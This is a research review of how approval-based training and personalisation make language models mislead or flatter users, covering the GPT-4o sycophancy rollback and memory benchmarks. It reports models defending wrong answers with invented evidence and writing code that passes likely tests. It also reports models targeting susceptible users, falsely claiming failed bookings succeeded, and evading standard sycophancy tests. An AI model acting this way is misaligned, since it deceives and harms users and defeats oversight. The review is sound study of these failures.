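Users often ask a model to explain its answer, but if training rewarded answers that people approved of, the explanation may be persuasive without being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people with limited time judge models' answers to questions about long passages and their solutions to programming problems. People approved of more answers after RLHF, but the answers were correct no more often. The rate at which people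 accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the passages and 18.3% on the programs. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people were likely to try. Probes that detected deliberately planted deception did not reliably detect this kind.

The models in that study are now old, and the judges had only a few minutes for each answer. The mechanism doesn't depend on either, because a reward based on approval is the same for a correct answer as for a wrong one that the judge accepts. Findeis and colleagues cite two other studies in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive or grammatical answers over accurate ones.

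Later work on features gives no reason to expect that rewarding approval will make answers more truthful, though it doesn't always make them less so. Movva and colleagues found that definitive answers did better on Reddit but definitive opinions did worse on PRISM, so confidence doesn't always win approval. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers because the embeddings probably can't represent correctness, so their method can't show whether confident wrong answers win approval. In Ferrao and colleagues' experiments, conventional preference training raised the smaller model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 61.4 but lowered the larger model's from 61.0 to 59.4. Adapters without style features scored higher than those with them, by 4.0 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger.

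### Tests that remain

Most of these explanations make predictions, and researchers have tested some of them by changing the data, a weight or a feature. Few of the tests change only the quality named in the explanation, and few repeat the analysis with a different model naming the qualities.

| Explanation | Test still needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Named features in a dataset | Rewrite responses so that only the named quality changes, and ask people to choose again | They make the same choices |
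| Written principles | Derive them again with another language model, and from scrambled choices | The principles change, or scrambled choices give equally accurate ones |
| Profiles that users correct | Repeat the experiments with chatbot responses | Corrections don't improve predictions |
| ArmoRM's attribute scores | Edit a response to change one attribute | Other attribute scores change just as much |
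| SARM's features | Have a second language model name them, then edit responses to match the names | The names disagree, or the edits don't activate the features |
| Rankings of single words | Train a policy on the reward model and count the words it uses | Low-ranked words become no rarer |
| Style features in the adapter | Look for the same changes in a conventionally trained policy | Its style features have hardly changed |

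A test that traced one preference from people's choices to the trained model's output would be more informative than any of these. LMArena voters' preference for headings and lists would suit such a test because it is strong, common and easy to count. Researchers could relabel the data so that formatted and plain responses won equally often, train one reward model on the original labels and another on the new ones, and then train a policy with each. The difference in how often the two policies used headings would be the effect of people's choices. If both policies still used more headings than human writers do, the shared excess would have to come from the starting model or from some other preference that favours headings indirectly.

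## Which preferences should be personal and which should stay shared?

A developer who could trace every preference from people's choices to the model's text would still have to decide which preferences should vary from user to user. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) distinguish between adapting a model to a person's style of communication, to their values, and to facts about them. Someone might want short answers, oppose abortion on religious grounds and have a nut allergy. A profile could record all three, but a mistake about the allergy could do much more harm than a mistake about length.

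### The case for personal preferences

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. The mismatches accumulate for someone with minority preferences on length, formality and detail at once. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement because people with minority tastes gain and everyone else loses nothing.

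The paper also answers several objections. Users who seem satisfied with a shared model have usually had nothing better to compare it with. Tastes change, but some, such as a preferred style, are fairly stable, and a system can track these separately from temporary needs such as urgency. A detailed profile could help a system manipulate its user, but Gârbacea replies that imposing the majority's norms on everyone is also a kind of manipulation.

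Evidence from real people supports a weaker claim. Personalised reward models have beaten shared ones by a few points of accuracy at most, and a weight fitted to a handful of choices can serve someone with mild tastes worse than the average would. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks, but also says that a few examples from each user are enough to improve results. Those examples can be supplied in a prompt. Pooling everyone's preferences may well serve people with unusual tastes badly, but that doesn't show that training on their individual judgements would serve them better.

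Gârbacea wants systems to adapt freely to preferences about style, tone, format and level of expertise. On value-laden or sensitive topics, they may adapt only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of content that harms others should be the same for everyone. The distinction depends on whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects other people.

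### Who sets the limits?

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, are more concerned with who should set the limits on personalisation, and they propose three tiers. The law sets the outer limits, such as a ban on personalising a model to incite genocide. Within the law, each developer sets its own limits. One might allow a model to adopt far-left or far-right values, while another permits only centrist ones. Within those limits, users decide the rest, such as reading level, style and what the system remembers.

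This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible, but it leaves a great deal to developers, whose motives include profit. Kirk and colleagues also don't assume that a personalised model gives people what they would want on reflection, especially if the system infers their preferences from behaviour.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A model can also accommodate disagreement without giving each person a different answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways of doing so:

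- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a public finds acceptable.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model takes a question $x$ and a perspective $a$, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects $a$.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population $G$ would, so that $P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)=P_G(y\mid x)$.

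*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism, in which the model is steered towards a particular perspective, here the individual's values. Feedback training can also serve the other kinds of pluralism. For instance, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to teach a single small model to present several perspectives.

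### The same three requests

Suppose one user wants a blunt critique of a cover letter and another asks whether assisted dying is wrong. A third asks how long to sear a steak to seal in its juices, falsely believing that searing does this.

| Approach | Cover letter | Assisted dying | Steak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preferences with some shared rules | Blunt | May reflect the user's values, with safeguards | Corrects the mistake |
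| Three tiers of limits | Blunt, because the user decides | May reflect the user's values if the developer allows it | Depends on the developer's policy |
| All reasonable answers | Several critiques in different tones | Sets out the main positions | Corrects the mistake, if the false belief doesn't count as reasonable |
| A requested perspective | Blunt | Argues from whichever view the user names | Corrects the mistake, unless the model treats the belief as a perspective to reflect |
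| A population's distribution | Blunt as often as the population would be | Takes each side as often as the population does | Repeats the mistake as often as the population would |

Tone is an easy case for personalisation because the user has said which tone they want, and that choice affects hardly anyone else. Giving them several critiques in different tones would waste their time, and picking at random from the tones people generally use would be worse.

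The best way to answer a question about assisted dying depends on why the user is asking. Someone deciding how to vote may want to see the main positions, while someone preparing for a debate needs the strongest case for one side. A researcher simulating an opinion poll needs answers that match the distribution of views in the population, but sampling from that distribution would give an individual user a side picked by chance. The riskiest policy is to infer the user's view and argue for it unasked, because a Catholic who asks about assisted dying may not be asking for a Catholic answer. A sensible default would be to present the range of views and take a side on request.

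The steak example shows a gap in two of the positions. Gârbacea wants accuracy to be universal because errors affect other people, but this error affects only the cook's dinner. No law forbids a model from agreeing with the cook, so under Kirk and colleagues' tiers the answer depends on company policy. A better reason to correct the mistake is that a belief is not a preference. The cook wants a juicy steak, and believing something false about searing doesn't mean they would choose to be misinformed. The model can still adapt the correction to the cook by making it blunt or gentle, or by adding some food chemistry.

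Someone also has to decide which questions have settled answers. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if evidence conclusively verifies it or an overwhelming majority agrees with it, and reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Taken literally, the second definition makes a myth reasonable if enough people believe it. The researchers allow for extra restrictions and warn about false balance, but their definitions leave open who should apply the restrictions.

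### Approval as a target

People may also approve of answers that agree with their mistakes. A system that learns from approval could then treat a belief as a preference, which can lead to *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery).

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

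OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward is 1.0 for an honest answer and 0.4 for a flattering one, while the reward from user ratings is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. The starting model writes both equally often, and the KL weight is 0.1.

| Share of the reward that comes from user ratings | Flattering answers after training |
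|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 88% |

The honest answer has the higher total reward as long as ratings make up less than 60% of that total. A few adjustments that each look harmless could together raise the ratings' share past that point.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. User approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when trial results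 are good.

This is strong evidence that users can approve of a model that has serious problems, but weaker evidence about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report removing the changes one at a time to isolate the cause. It used the ratings to train one model for everybody, so the failure didn't depend on personalisation.

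### Learning whom to please

A model that can tell users apart could learn to flatter only those who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own responses. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, uses separate good and bad examples instead of preference pairs.

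There were four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | The user acting and enjoying the result | To leave out the dangers |
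| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background text described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed the description of gullibility.

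Harm to 2% of users is easy to miss. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two susceptible users on average, and none about 13% of the time. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

The remedies helped only partly. Mixing in safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training set. Another remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about the reservation, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

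Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour. Their study therefore shows what a model can learn in training if such users exist, but not how common they are. Wen and colleagues found that real people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, which makes the general mechanism more plausible, though the model in their experiments was not tailored to individual judges.

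A more accurate personalised reward model wouldn't solve this problem. If a susceptible user gives a thumbs-up to a response that encourages them to take drugs, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will score that response highly. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate model for each user would make the problem worse, but they didn't test this.

### How assistants personalise in practice

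Current assistants seem to personalise mainly by adding text to the prompt. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add remembered facts and preferences at the start of each conversation, though this account relies partly on system prompts that outsiders extracted. ChatGPT can save a memory after any turn, and Claude can save one at the end of a session. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini can also use a person's search history, and that Meta's assistant can use their Facebook and Instagram activity.

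None of this requires a separately trained model for each user. Even the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update were used to train a model that everyone shared. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. By then, according to Kirk and colleagues, it had offered customers fine-tuning, specialised assistants and a memory feature. Of these, only fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and the data a customer supplies for it may not reflect one person's judgements. Companies reveal little about how they extract memories or tell the model to use them.

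Because these systems personalise through context, we also need to know how context affects a trained model. Jain and colleagues had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, and the students made an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from posts on a Reddit forum, where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the writer had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the responses and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

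Each model answered without context, with a student's conversations, and with a short memory profile distilled from them:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
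| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile contained less information than the full conversations, yet it had a much larger effect on three models. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts. Conversations unrelated to the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so not all of the increase comes from adapting to a person. GPT 5.1, the newest model in the study, shows that the increase is avoidable, though it still sided with the writer in 41% of answers.

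Political explanations followed a different pattern. The students rated how closely explanations by two of the models matched their own views. Context alone made no significant difference, but the match improved when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model's understanding was very accurate than when it had none. The researchers' prompt asked only for an explanation of a policy, so these ratings measure the kind of unrequested tailoring that seemed risky for assisted dying.

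Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on harder cases. In 200 of their test items, a memory was irrelevant to the question but might still affect the answer. In another 200, a remembered belief or trait might lead the model to agree when it should be objective. The median model failed 53% of the first set and 97% of the second. These rates don't apply to everyday conversations, because the researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail.

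The benchmark also included 100 items where the model needed its memories, since a model could otherwise do well by ignoring them all. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the two harmful sets, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories. Avoiding bad uses of memory and making good use of it are therefore partly separate skills. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) divides the task further, testing whether a system ignores a memory, limits its influence, updates it or uses it when appropriate.

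Williams and colleagues changed the training, while the memory studies changed only the prompt, so neither can show whether training on approval makes a model more sycophantic when it later sees a profile. The GPT-4o update doesn't answer this either, because it changed the feedback and memory together. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. A better experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with user ratings in its reward and one without, and test each with and without a memory profile. If the profile raised sycophancy more in the copy trained on ratings, then training on ratings and memory would be reinforcing each other's effects.

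### When the aims conflict

Personalisation can undermine control if a system treats a user's stated setting as just more evidence of their taste. Suppose someone asks for blunt feedback, but their history suggests they like warmth. The inferred profile adds 2 points of reward to a warm reply, and the setting adds 1 point to a blunt one. If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, the trained policy would write the warm one 73% of the time with a KL weight of 1, and almost always with a weight of 0.1.

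A larger bonus for the setting would make this less likely, but it's safer to treat the setting as a requirement. The system would first rule out replies that aren't blunt, then use the profile to choose among the rest. Gârbacea likewise wants stated preferences to take precedence over inferred ones, and users to be able to override or reset what the system has learned. A system that follows the profile against an explicit request isn't controllable, even if the profile is right about what the user usually enjoys. It may be right, since PRISM's participants were poor at predicting their own choices.

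A compact user profile is hard to interpret. P-RLHF can store about 41,000 numbers for each user, and if the system mistook politeness for a preference for long answers, nobody could find the error by reading those numbers. The user could delete the whole profile but couldn't correct that one error. Gârbacea recommends profiles that people can inspect, which is easier with a written summary like the one PLUS produces.

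However, readable profiles can expose private information. If a profile contains "Prefers short, encouraging answers since starting treatment for depression", a colleague who glances at the screen learns about the treatment, which the system doesn't need to know to set its tone. Storing only "prefers short, encouraging answers" would avoid this, but the system may need to know about the treatment if the user later asks whether they can drink alcohol with their medication. Sensitive facts could go in a separate store that the system consults only when they are relevant, but the failures in PersistBench suggest that models are not yet good at judging relevance.

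Hiding the same facts in a vector wouldn't necessarily protect them. Gârbacea points out that systems can infer health, politics and finances from harmless-looking preferences. Users might be unable to read their own profiles in vector form, while someone with the right software could.

Privacy also conflicts with convenience. Kirk and colleagues note that asking people for explicit feedback makes them do unpaid work, and that people from minority communities may have to do the most because the defaults suit them least. Inferring preferences from behaviour avoids that work but makes profiling without consent more likely. One compromise is to show users each inference and let them confirm or reject it before it affects any answers. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, such corrections improved predictions about films and moral dilemmas. Chatbot users would probably tolerate only a few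 of these questions, so the system should reserve them for inferences that are sensitive or would change its answers most.
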